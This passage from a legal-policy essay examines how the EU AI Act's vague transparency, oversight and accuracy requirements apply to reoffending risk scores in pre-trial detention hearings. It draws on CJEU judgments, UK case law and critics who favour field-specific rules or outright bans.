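The Act leaves many of these decisions to the people who build and use the systems, so it matters how those people think about risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied this in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), which draws on 38 interviews in five member states with people who develop, sell or use AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA warns that people may use AI without fully understanding its risks, which makes any harm harder to put right.

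Providers relied on human oversight to reduce risks, understandably, since Article 14 describes it that way. But this allows the company to expect the judge to correct the tool's flaws, while the judge assumes that the company has already tested it. The trials in Dane County and elsewhere give little reason to think that judges will reliably make up for a weak score. Ben Green's worry that oversight requirements legitimise flawed tools looks more plausible if companies reason this way, although the interviews cannot show that anyone sold a worse product as a result.

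None of the law enforcement respondents mentioned the presumption of innocence, even though the Commission had named it in Recital 38 of its 2021 draft as a right that opaque police systems could endanger. The right is also directly relevant to a risk score, because the court has not convicted the man of the burglary and the tool compares him with other people who reoffended. If the company's records count arrests that never led to a conviction, the score may also treat earlier suspicions as guilt.

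The law enforcement group was very small. Thirty-eight interviews across five fields average fewer than eight per field, so a few different respondents could have changed the result. People may also know about a right without mentioning it in an interview. The finding therefore does not show that police forces in general ignore the presumption of innocence, but it does identify a risk for Article 27, which also relies on someone to think of the relevant harms. Naming the presumption of innocence in the template form for police and courts would take almost no effort.

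The fields that FRA compared share the same Articles 13 to 15, but the surrounding rules and the consequences of a mistake differ:

| | Policing | Asylum | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a wrong output may cost the person | Liberty | Protection from persecution | Income |
| Duty to tell the person about the system | Through the law enforcement directive, with exceptions | Article 26(11) directly | Article 26(11) directly |
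| Entry in the EU database | Closed to the public | Closed to the public | Open to the public |
| How an error may come to light | Poorly: a detained suspect cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble | Poorly: a person whom the state has sent back may be unable to complain | Better: a claimant notices the missing payment and can produce records |

A company that sold AI systems to benefits offices, asylum authorities and courts could write "A human reviews every output" in the instructions for use for all three. That review would be a fairly strong safeguard in a benefits office, where a caseworker can ask for payslips and restore a wrongly refused payment with arrears. It would be a weak one in asylum and detention cases. An asylum officer may have no documents to check, and a wrong refusal can be irreversible. A judge can release a detained suspect later but cannot undo the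 weeks in custody.

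## What rules written for criminal justice say

The AI Act uses the same words for a benefits office and a criminal court, but police and courts must also follow laws that apply only to them. Judges have interpreted some of these laws in detail, including what an official must do before acting on a match found by a computer. Researchers and public bodies have added checklists and guidance. Together these texts answer several questions that Articles 13 to 15 leave open, although some of the answers are also unclear.

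### Article 11 of the law enforcement directive

The EU's Directive 2016/680, on data protection in law enforcement, already applies, unlike the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. EU or national law can authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

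Article 22 of the GDPR is similar, but it also lets a company justify an automated decision by the person's consent or the needs of a contract. The police cannot use either ground, which makes sense because a suspect cannot consent freely. But when a company relies on either ground, the GDPR expressly guarantees the person's right to express a view and contest the decision, while Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive mentions only human intervention.

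On its face, Article 11 does not cover the detention hearing, because a judge makes the decision. The word "solely" limits Article 11 just as it limits the AI Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile. A court could avoid Article 11 by having a person review the score before the decision, even if that person always agreed with it.

Other articles of the directive may help the defendant more. Under Article 7, authorities must, as far as practicable, check the quality of personal data before they pass them on. They must also add information that lets the recipient assess how accurate and complete the data are, and notify the recipient without delay if data turn out to be wrong. Under Article 14, the defendant can ask for the data and any available information about their origin. His lawyer might then discover that a missed court date came from another man's file. But this right of access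 does not cover how the tool weighs the data, member states may restrict it to protect an investigation, and the answer may arrive after the hearing.

Article 7 of the directive also requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A risk score fits neither category well, because it is a forecast rather than a fact about the defendant, as a conviction is, and no person made the assessment. If the clerk files the score next to the defendant's convictions, the judge may treat the two alike, and the directive does not clearly forbid this.

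### When a score is itself the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a company can avoid the GDPR's rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

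Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that calculating the score could be such a decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not explain a calculation it did not know.

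Article 86 of the AI Act has much the same gap when the probation service calculates a score and a judge decides. If the Court's reasoning also applied to Article 11 of the directive, the probation service would be making an automated decision whenever judges drew strongly on its scores. National law would then have to authorise the scoring and provide safeguards, even though a judge signs the final decision. This is an inference, since the judgment interprets only the GDPR, but the directive uses nearly the same words.

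The judgment does not specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet the test. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, notes that it was less clear that the score was itself a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The test would probably not cover judges in Utah, who often departed from the tool's recommendations. It might cover prison staff in Catalonia, who rarely did, although agreement alone does not prove that a score influenced them.

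Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be better evidence. In Dane County, seeing the tool's output reduced releases without cash bail by 13 percentage points in one group of defendants. A lawyer could argue either way whether this means officials drew "strongly" on the score.

The United Kingdom has since moved in the other direction. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards such as information about the decision and a chance to contest it. These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a term the Act leaves the government to define. An authority could therefore try to avoid them by adding a reviewer who does very little.

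### How officials must review a match

The most detailed European rules on human review come from a case about air passengers. Airlines must send booking data, such as names, itineraries and means of payment, to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's computers check the data against databases of wanted people and against fixed criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. They check every passenger, including those who give no reason for suspicion.

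The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged this system, and the CJEU gave judgment on 21 June 2022 (C-817/19). The Court noted that at least five out of six people the automated processing flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. At that rate, staff in a unit that received 600 matches in a month would have to discard at least 500.

The underlying law requires staff to review each match individually by "non-automated means". This is hardly more precise than Article 14 of the AI Act, because a glance at the screen is also non-automated. The CJEU had already required an individual re-examination of this kind in an earlier case about traffic and location data. In 2022 it explained what the review has to involve:

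- The unit must have clear, precise and objective criteria for the review, so that its staff treat similar cases alike.
- The reviewer must check whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- If the review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The unit must keep records of the automated processing and of the human review.
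- Authorities that act on a match must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the computer's result.

These rules settle several questions that Article 14 leaves open. Someone must review every match before the police receive it, not just watch the system as a whole. The reviewer applies a threshold that police and judges already know from criminal procedure, reasonable suspicion. If that threshold is not met, the passenger gets the benefit of the doubt.

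The Court also held that the matching criteria must take account of circumstances in a person's favour as well as those against them, and that the unit must review the criteria regularly to reduce wrong matches. Criteria that look neutral are unlawful if they put people of a certain religion or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage. A reoffending tool that counted only convictions and missed court dates would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because nothing in a defendant's favour could lower his score.

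Not all of this applies to the detention hearing. An official who reviews a match can look for evidence that the passenger is involved in a crime now, but a reoffending score concerns a crime that has not happened. Bail decisions would therefore need their own equivalent of "reasonable suspicion".

The judgment is also stricter than the AI Act about who does the checking. When the police later ask a passenger information unit for a passenger's data, a court or an independent authority must normally approve the request first. That authority must not be involved in the investigation and must be neutral between the parties. The Court held that the unit itself cannot give this approval because it is too closely linked to the police. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such rule, so police officers can oversee a system that their own force bought and uses.

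### Self-learning systems and the right to a remedy

The law on passenger data requires "pre-determined" criteria. According to the CJEU, this excludes self-learning AI systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match. Human review could then become pointless, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy in court because they could not show that a result was discriminatory.

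This prohibition clearly allows a table of points and clearly bars a system that adjusts its own weights every night, but it is ambiguous in harder cases. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on ten years of records, has an expert approve it, and then installs it without letting it learn any further. The Court's wording seems to allow the network because it cannot change its own criteria, but the Court's reasons count against it because it is just as opaque as a network that keeps learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the judgment, quotes both the wording and the reasons.

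The Court held that, before any court case, the authorities do not have to show a passenger the criteria, but must make sure that the passenger can understand well enough how the criteria and the programs work to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

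Article 13 of the AI Act contains nothing like this for the affected person. A similar rule for the detention hearing would entitle the defendant to a plain account of how the tool works, and his lawyer to the table of points. Secrecy would be harder to justify there than for passenger data, where a smuggler who knew the criteria could book a different route. Even so, the Court gave passengers access to the criteria in court.

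EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regrets in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the judges did not strike the law down. EDRi has a point, since the Court accepted a system with so many wrong matches partly because people check them. The European Commission also pointed to safeguards to justify its 2021 draft of the AI Act. Unlike the Commission, the Court specified what the checking involves before it accepted the system.

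National governments were slow to follow the judgment. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that members of the European Parliament were already worried in November 2022 about attempts to circumvent it, particularly for flights within the EU. In March 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave further advice in *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*. The Maltese authority's summary, IDPC's *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), mentions an "urgent need" to amend national laws, almost three years after the judgment. This is evidence of slow compliance in general, but it does not show whether staff are reviewing matches as the Court requires.

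### *Bridges* and the duty to check for bias

In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on live face recognition in a case Edward Bridges had brought against South Wales Police. UK public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, a phrase at least as vague as anything in the AI Act. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the force had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, and that Bridges did not have to prove it was. On their reading, the duty already applies when an authority buys a tool and continues for as long as it uses the tool.

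The court found that having officers check each match did not remove the need for such an investigation, because people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces. It also found the legal basis for the deployments inadequate because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. *Bridges* is a rare case in which judges found police technology unlawful partly because the rules were too vague.

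Under the judgment, commercial secrecy does not excuse police forces from their duty to "satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification" that the software has no unacceptable bias. In the running example, a court under the same duty could not rely on the company's assurance alone that its score is fair. It would have to test the tool or have it independently tested.

The word "unacceptable" still needs a definition, because the same tool can be fair by one measure and biased by another, as the dispute about COMPAS showed. *Bridges* settles who must investigate and when, but not which kind of equality they should look for.

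### ALGO-CARE and the survey of British tools

Marion Oswald and three co-authors published the ALGO-CARE checklist for police algorithms in 2018, drawing on experience with HART. Durham Constabulary used this tool to find people with a medium risk of reoffending, who could then avoid prosecution by completing a four-month programme. The eight letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. "Challengeable" and "explainable" are separate items, so a force cannot assume that a suspect can contest a score because an officer understands it. However, the checklist contains questions instead of thresholds, and the police force using it answers them itself.

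The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted an ethical charter for courts in the same year. Under the charter, people should learn whether AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and have the right to object so that a court hears the case directly. This would help the defendant, who may otherwise never find out about the score, but the charter is not binding.

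Guidance of this kind has not ensured that reviewers can do their job. In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) surveyed tools used in the British criminal justice system, drawing on published documents, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. They found tools in use at almost every stage from patrol planning to prison, but no complete list of them. Authorities often describe the tools as advisory and hold the official responsible for the decision. Zilka and colleagues object that this arrangement is valuable only if the official can verify or challenge the output, and that officials often cannot.

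Their example from prisons shows why. A tool uses intelligence reports, among other information, to suggest a security category for each prisoner, and staff can change the category. If an unnamed informant has claimed that a prisoner is planning to escape, an officer who doubts the suggested category may be unable to check the claim, and so may not know whether to overrule the tool. Zilka and colleagues add that local managers are supposed to make sure that the tool is fair and works properly, but are unlikely to be equipped to do so.

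Some police forces also consult ethics committees, often made up of volunteers. These committees tend to see a project after the force has spent a lot of time and money on it, and may feel pressure to approve it. The survey did not measure how often officials or committees miss errors, and some of the tools may have changed since 2022. The survey does identify a problem that a checklist cannot solve, because a force can assign every responsibility and still have nobody with the data, skills and time to carry it out.

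Zilka and colleagues also warn that errors can pass from one tool to the next. Suppose two men of the same age each commit six thefts. Forecasting software sends extra patrols to the first man's street, and the police arrest him three times but the second man only once. A court tool that adds a point for each arrest then scores the first man two points higher, although both men behaved the same way.

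The judge could not see this from the score or the file, because all three arrests did happen. The court tool's developer might miss it too, especially if police started using the patrol software after the tool was tested. The AI Act might not help, because on the European Commission's reading, crime maps that profile nobody are not high-risk. Someone would have to examine both tools together to find the error.

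British practice is more precise about what a score predicts. The probation service's OGRS score estimates proven reoffending within one and two years, which leaves out arrests and pending cases. One version covers all recordable offences and another only violent ones. A separate score estimates the risk of a seriously harmful offence within two years. People with a high general score may reoffend quickly but are comparatively unlikely to commit a serious offence, and a judge who saw only "high" could easily assume that they were likely to commit one.

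### The three requirements rewritten for the detention hearing

These rules can be a starting point for writing more specific versions of Articles 13, 14 and 15 for the running example. No legislature has adopted the rules in the fourth column of the table. The last column lists each rule's sources and marks the parts invented for illustration.

| Requirement | General wording | Open question | Possible rule | Basis |
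|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "Sufficiently transparent" for deployers | Who else must understand the score, and what may they see? | Before the hearing, the court gives the defence the score, the data behind it, their origin and the points for each item. Otherwise the judge must ignore the score. | Moore and colleagues want the defence to know the data, their origin and the logic. The CJEU gives passengers access to the criteria in court. Invented: the duty to ignore the score. |
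| Human oversight | People can "effectively" oversee the system | What must the judge do with each score? | The judge compares the entries with the court file and records why the score did or did not affect the decision. The score must never be the only ground for detention. | The CJEU requires review criteria and records for passenger matches. Sargeant and colleagues propose recorded reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Invented: the comparison with the file. |
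| Accuracy | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | Which event, over what period, and which errors? | The provider reports how many released defendants with each score committed a violent offence within six months that led to a conviction, and how many of the others in each group it rated "high". An independent auditor repeats the test locally every three years. | Moore and colleagues want specific predictions and local audits, and cite California's three-year interval. Invented: violence, convictions and six months. |

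Suppose the tool adds one point for each missed court date, and the clerk has entered one that belongs to another man. Under the first rule, the defence lawyer would see the entry and its source, and could ask for the score to be corrected from seven to six. If the lawyer overlooked the error, the judge could still find it under the oversight rule. The accuracy rule would not help, because a single wrong entry hardly affects the figures for a whole court.

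Following the rules would also take time. If checking the entries and writing reasons added five minutes to each hearing, a court with 24 cases in a morning would need another two hours. If a court adopted the rules without more judges or fewer cases, its judges would probably write very short reasons.

A small court would struggle to apply the accuracy rule because it has too few cases. Suppose the court releases 20 defendants with a score of seven each year, and three of them commit a violent offence. The rate is 15%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. After three years, with nine such offences among 60 people, the range would still be about 7% to 27%. The court would have to pool its data with similar courts, but Moore and colleagues recommend local audits because a score may mean different things in different places.

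The rule "The score must never be the only ground for detention" has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 11, because a judge can nearly always find another ground, such as one old conviction. Lawmakers could instead require that the other facts justify detention by themselves. That would be much clearer, but the score could then never change a decision from release to detention, and the court would have little reason to buy it except to identify people it can release.

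Written reasons can also become a formality, since a judge could end every decision with "the score is consistent with my own assessment". Sargeant and colleagues think a duty to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with a tool is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but accept that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. They are more sceptical of the written warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in *Loomis*. Judges have a limited ability to evaluate risk tools, and a warning may not stop a high score from influencing them.

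## General wording, field-specific rules or prohibition

Lawmakers could respond to the AI Act's unclear terms by writing precise rules for detention hearings. They could instead keep the general terms and leave standards bodies, authorities and courts to work out what those terms require. They could also ban some tools if they think no wording would make these tools acceptable. Several critics favour different approaches for different systems.

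### The case for open terms

Legal theorists distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from open terms, such as a duty to drive carefully. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), where "standards" means open terms, not technical standards. A precise rule takes more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. An open term takes more effort to use, because everyone who has to obey or enforce it must work out what it means. Precise rules are therefore more worthwhile for situations that occur often, and open terms for situations that are rare or vary a lot.

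This supports open terms in a law that covers both water supplies and job applications. It supports a precise rule for detention hearings, because courts hold many of them and they are fairly similar. Suppose 200 courts each spend 20 hours working out what "effective" oversight of a risk score requires. Together they spend 4,000 hours and may still reach different answers. If lawmakers could settle the question in 1,000 hours, they could write a rule, rewrite it twice as the technology changed, and still save time.

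In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every general rule leaves some cases uncertain, because lawmakers can't foresee them all. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but people could disagree about roller skates. If lawmakers had required every risk tool to show the points for each item, the rule would have suited a table of points, but not a language model that reads the whole file and describes the risk in words. Article 13 covers both because it requires that the court can interpret the output.

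In 2021 the European Commission considered legislating sector by sector, but chose a "horizontal" law that applies across sectors. Cserne, Ducato and Živković, in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, explain that the main justification was to remove trade barriers by replacing different national rules with uniform ones. A company could then sell the same risk-scoring tool to courts in Lisbon and Helsinki without redesigning it.

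Cserne and colleagues welcome the horizontal approach, but point out that many high-risk uses, including law enforcement, do not take place in a market. The company sells its tool in a market, but the defendant in a detention hearing is not a customer, and criminal procedure differs between countries. The Commission's reason for the horizontal approach is therefore more persuasive for rules on what the tool must log than for rules on what the judge must do with the score.

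Some companies also prefer open terms. SAP, a German software company, told Hacker and colleagues that the law cannot predict every use. It said the law should set out principles and leave the rest to manufacturers, because their business depends on reliable technology. This is plausible when the customer suffers from a bad product, but a court that buys a bad risk score may never notice, and the people it harms are not the company's customers.

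The Act contains one important precise element, the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, reports the Commission's argument that a fixed list creates certainty because providers don't have to judge for themselves whether their system is high-risk. Edwards, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objects that there are no reviewable criteria for why some systems are on the list and others are not. Cserne and colleagues add that such lists go out of date quickly. A rule that judges must catch 80% of wrong scores would be open to both objections.

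### Does the Act already demand too much?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), she argues that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problems. A company that could not comply because a technical standard was missing may still be waiting for that standard when the new deadline arrives.

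Raposo's examples suggest that she prefers specific rules to general wording, even though precise rules often add obligations. She complains that the same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that suits one field is "close to meaningless" in another. She also praises the Omnibus for banning AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent, because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

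But Raposo does not think precision is always useful. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. She doubts the practical value of this threshold because only a few developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. A precise limit on needless detentions would have a similar problem. If the law allowed a court to detain no more than 10% of the defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody could check whether the court complied, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

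Others disagree about the source of the burden. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in applying the Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Another Verfassungsblog article (2026) objects that his "drawbacks" were the effects of regulation, not the known problems of using high-risk AI in sensitive areas. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that companies can show compliance without technical standards. In her view, the Act legally needs national enforcement authorities, many of which were also late. Raposo is right that companies lack guidance, but this alone does not show that the obligations are excessive, because a vague duty can still demand very little.

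### Who should decide which risks are acceptable?

*How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) objects mainly to who decides what the open terms mean. Article 9 of the 2021 draft required the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged acceptable", and the final Act uses almost the same phrase. The provider makes this judgement, although it wants to sell the system and the risks include violations of fundamental rights. The company in the running example might find that its tool gives high scores to 30% of the people who would not reoffend, and decide that this is acceptable.

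Lawyers have long regarded excessive discretion for officials as a threat to the rule of law. Smuha and colleagues extend this concern to private companies that are given discretion without enough guidance on how to use it. A company's discretion may be harder to control than an official's. A defendant can appeal against a judge's decision to detain him, but the company decides which error rate is acceptable long before his arrest and records that decision in an internal file.

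They also think the draft applied the wrong test. Under human rights law, an interference with a fundamental right must be necessary and proportionate, but the draft required providers to manage risks and left it unclear who would check necessity and proportionality. A company could follow every step of Article 9 without anyone asking whether the court needs a risk score.

Smuha and colleagues would require independent checks for more systems before they go on sale, and suggest that providers consult the people affected. Neither reform would need separate rules for each field. Their criticism of Article 10, on data, is closer to an argument for a field-specific rule. They observe that nothing in the draft seemed to prevent authorities from using arrests as a proxy for crimes.

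However, they propose that such assumptions must be "reasonable and adequate", which is as vague as the terms they criticise. They also object that the draft's requirement for data sets to be complete and free of errors may be unrealistic. Lawmakers later softened that requirement to "the best extent possible". Even critics of vague wording sometimes need it, because a precise rule would be impossible to meet.

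### Separate laws for separate sectors

Hacker and colleagues want a more sectoral approach. They would take employment, credit scoring and insurance out of Annex III and regulate them in separate laws. Medical devices, machinery and similar products would follow their existing safety laws, which lawmakers would update for AI.

Hacker and colleagues based their study on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. Many companies complained that they had to document the same thing twice or follow contradictory rules. For example, the law on medical devices requires clinical evidence before a product receives the CE mark, while the AI Act appears to require the mark first. Hacker and colleagues aim both to protect people's rights and to make the rules workable for business, so sectoral law is not necessarily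 stricter. Some of the civil society groups worried that streamlining would weaken protection.

The study does not propose a separate law for criminal justice, and its reasoning only partly applies there. Banks already follow detailed rules on validating their models, so removing credit scoring from Annex III might reduce protection only slightly. Courts that use risk scores have data protection law and some useful judgments to follow, but nothing as detailed. Field-specific rules for courts would have to supplement the AI Act, because removing risk scores from the Act now would leave defendants worse off.

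The proposal for employment is a more helpful model. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which the treaties do not allow it to use for workers' rights. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a directive based on the EU's social policy powers, and using those powers would require the Commission to consult employers and trade unions. The EU has also passed directives on the rights of suspects. Lawmakers could amend the one on the right to information in criminal proceedings so that the defence receives any risk score and the data behind it. But the treaties do not give defence lawyers a formal role like that of trade unions, so lawmakers would have to make sure that somebody spoke for defendants.

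### Fragmentation, gaps and capture

Separate laws can contradict each other. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Hacker and colleagues point out that the EU's directive on platform work, which covers people such as delivery riders, has no such exception. A delivery platform that used emotion recognition for safety could therefore comply with the AI Act but break the directive.

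People and data also move between fields. Smuha and colleagues imagine a tool that assesses teenagers' risk of reoffending to find those who need therapy. Other authorities then use the results to decide about benefits or school places, even though some of the teenagers have never been convicted of a crime. A rule that applied only in criminal courts would protect a teenager at a hearing, but not when the benefits office used the score. A general law is better suited to this problem, if it covers the new use.

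Lawmakers can also leave a gap when they move rules from one law to another. In May 2026, the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate law on machinery. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that would explain why. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

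Hacker and colleagues anticipated this risk and proposed that any product sector without updated rules by 2 August 2028 would automatically come back under the AI Act. A similar fallback for criminal justice would be easy to write. The general requirements would apply until specific rules replaced them. This would prevent a complete gap, but the specific rules could still be weak.

A rule is quite likely to be weak if the agencies it regulates have too much influence over it. Edwards warns that national regulators can become bottlenecks or come under industry's influence. In criminal justice, the danger comes from public bodies as well as companies. An interior ministry that runs the police and also drafts the rules for their software has little reason to make those rules demanding. A general law offers some protection against this, because people who care about consumers or patients also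 help write it.

Hacker and colleagues give an example of what can happen when national governments have too much freedom. The Act strictly limits live face recognition by the police in public places, but with authorisation they can search recorded images in connection with any specific criminal offence, however minor. The police could record a public square continuously and search for faces a few days later. In a country that criminalises participation in an LGBTQ+ parade, they could identify the marchers this way. Although Hacker and colleagues want lighter paperwork for banks, they suggest banning these police searches in public places, except for serious crimes.

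### Fair Trials' case for a ban

Fair Trials, which campaigns for fair criminal justice, argues in its *EU Commission ‘AI Act’ Consultation* (2021) that no safeguard short of a ban can prevent the harm from some systems. It wanted to prohibit police and courts from using AI to predict, profile or assess people's risk of criminal behaviour, including for decisions on pre-trial detention, sentencing and probation. It also wanted to ban maps that forecast where crimes will happen. The final Act bans crime predictions only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

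Fair Trials gives three main reasons. Police and court records reflect who the authorities chose to pursue, so tools trained on them reproduce discrimination. Predictions also undermine the presumption of innocence by treating people as likely criminals because they resemble others who offended. Finally, some machine-learning systems are so opaque that a defendant cannot understand or challenge their results.

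The organisation's main example is the Top400 programme, which Amsterdam started in 2015 with the police and social services to identify the young people most likely to commit crimes. Its criteria included arrests that had not led to a charge, frequent changes of school and earlier police surveillance. A third of the people on the list were young Dutch Moroccan men. This proportion alone does not prove that the tool discriminated, because we would need to know how often each group offended. But the criteria are a good reason for suspicion, since a boy could move up the list because the police had already watched him.

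Opacity is the weakest reason for a complete ban, because a ban on opaque models would be enough to address it and would still allow a table of points that the defence can inspect. The argument from the presumption of innocence applies to more than tools. A judge who detains a suspect to prevent further offences is also making a prediction, with or without a tool, and European human rights law permits this in some cases. The tool adds statistics about other people to the basis for that prediction. Fair Trials could reply that a judge must at least give reasons specific to the suspect, whereas the tool can only compare him with a group. This is a real difference, although a judge's expectations also come partly from earlier defendants.

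Fair Trials also says that AI in criminal justice should not be "any less than certain". No forecast of human behaviour, including a judge's, can meet this standard, so requiring it amounts to demanding a ban.

If lawmakers refused to ban the systems, Fair Trials wanted at least the following safeguards:

- Independent experts test each system for bias before and during its use, and the law prohibits a system that fails to prove it does not discriminate.
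- Affected people learn that the authorities used AI, and receive an explanation that they can understand.
- Decision-makers give written reasons for each case, including how much weight they gave to the system's assessment.
- People can challenge both the decision and the system, and companies cannot withhold relevant information as a trade secret.

These are mostly field-specific rules. Fair Trials would also judge whether a system is explainable by whether the defence can exercise its rights effectively. This would settle an ambiguity in Article 13 by requiring explanations that work for the defendant as well as the court. But the threshold would still be vague, because somebody would have to decide what an effective defence requires.

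The first safeguard might amount to a ban in many countries. Fair Trials reports that most member states do not collect criminal justice data by ethnicity, and that some prohibit it. Without this data, a company could not prove that its score treats ethnic groups equally, even if it does. Supporters of a ban may welcome this result, but it might surprise lawmakers who adopted the safeguard as a compromise.

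### Are unaided judges any better?

A common reply to supporters of a ban is that people are also biased and inconsistent, and Fair Trials itself provides some of the evidence. In Council of Europe countries, 40% of foreign prisoners were in pre-trial detention, compared with 25% of all prisoners. Some of this difference may have legitimate causes, such as a higher risk that defendants without local ties will leave the country. But Fair Trials also reports that people from certain ethnic groups receive longer sentences. Police officers and judges made these decisions mostly without AI, and they would continue to make them under a ban.

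In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges gave more weight to race and overreacted to violence in other cases, which supports this reply. A tool's score would not change because of yesterday's case. It is also easier to test one tool on thousands of files than to find out how hundreds of judges think.

Fair Trials argues that tools learn from the bias in human decisions rather than removing it, and may reinforce it through feedback loops. A biased tool may affect people in every court that buys it, rather than only those in one biased judge's courtroom. Defendants may also find it harder to challenge a number that looks objective.

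Whether a risk tool improves on human judgment depends on the tool and the judge. In Dane County, for example, a tool changed some decisions without clearly improving the results. Human bias therefore justifies comparing courts with and without a tool, but not assuming that the tool will help.

The reply is much weaker for emotion recognition and lie detectors. Smuha and colleagues consider emotion recognition pseudoscientific and would ban it for law enforcement without exception. If a tool cannot detect what it is supposed to detect, it cannot correct a police officer's prejudice. Clearer wording in Article 15 would help only if it excluded the tool completely.

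A ban can also remove protection for victims. Fair Trials' proposal might cover VioGén, a tool Spanish police use in cases of partner violence, because it assesses the risk of a crime and leads to police action. Smuha and colleagues cite VioGén as a warning about overreliance, because 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had received a low or non-specific risk rating. The figure is alarming, but it leaves out the women whom the police protected because of a high rating. A ban could exempt tools that protect victims, but lawmakers would have to define them precisely, since the police could describe almost any risk score as a way to protect future victims.

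### Unclear rules or harmful tools?

The three camps disagree partly about where the harm comes from. One way to test this is to ask which problems would remain if the law were perfectly clear. A clear duty to check each entry would help the man whose file contains someone else's missed court date. A clear duty to test the installed software could have exposed the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's tool. If a simple check can find such errors, they are little reason to ban the score.

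Rules would help less with arrest records. A law could require developers to use convictions instead, but the police would still influence who appears in court. And no rule could let a court know what this man will do from the proportion of similar defendants who reoffended. Anyone who thinks it wrong to detain him partly because of that proportion will want a ban even if the score is accurate and the defence can inspect it, while people who object only to errors and secrecy should prefer precise rules.

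### Who bears the cost until the courts decide?

Courts clarify open terms by interpreting them, but this takes time. The EU adopted its law on air passenger data in 2016, but the Court of Justice did not explain what human review of a match involves until 2022. The Court has an urgent procedure for people in custody, but a national court must first refer a question to it. A defendant detained for six weeks may be released before anyone has decided whether the oversight was "effective".

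Each approach puts the cost of this uncertainty on different people:

| Approach | Before a court rules | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | The company sells the tool on its own reading of the Act | Defendants, if the reading is too lax; the company, if it spends more than the law requires |
| Field-specific rules | The company sells the tool if it meets the rules | Defendants, for any harm the rules overlook; courts and companies, for the extra checks |
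| Prohibition | Nobody may sell or use the tool | Companies, and any defendants whom a good tool would have helped to release |

Raposo observes that uncertainty favours those with enough lawyers, money and time. Her concern is industry, but the point applies even more strongly to defendants, because a small company can wait for guidance or sell something else, and a defendant in custody has no such options.

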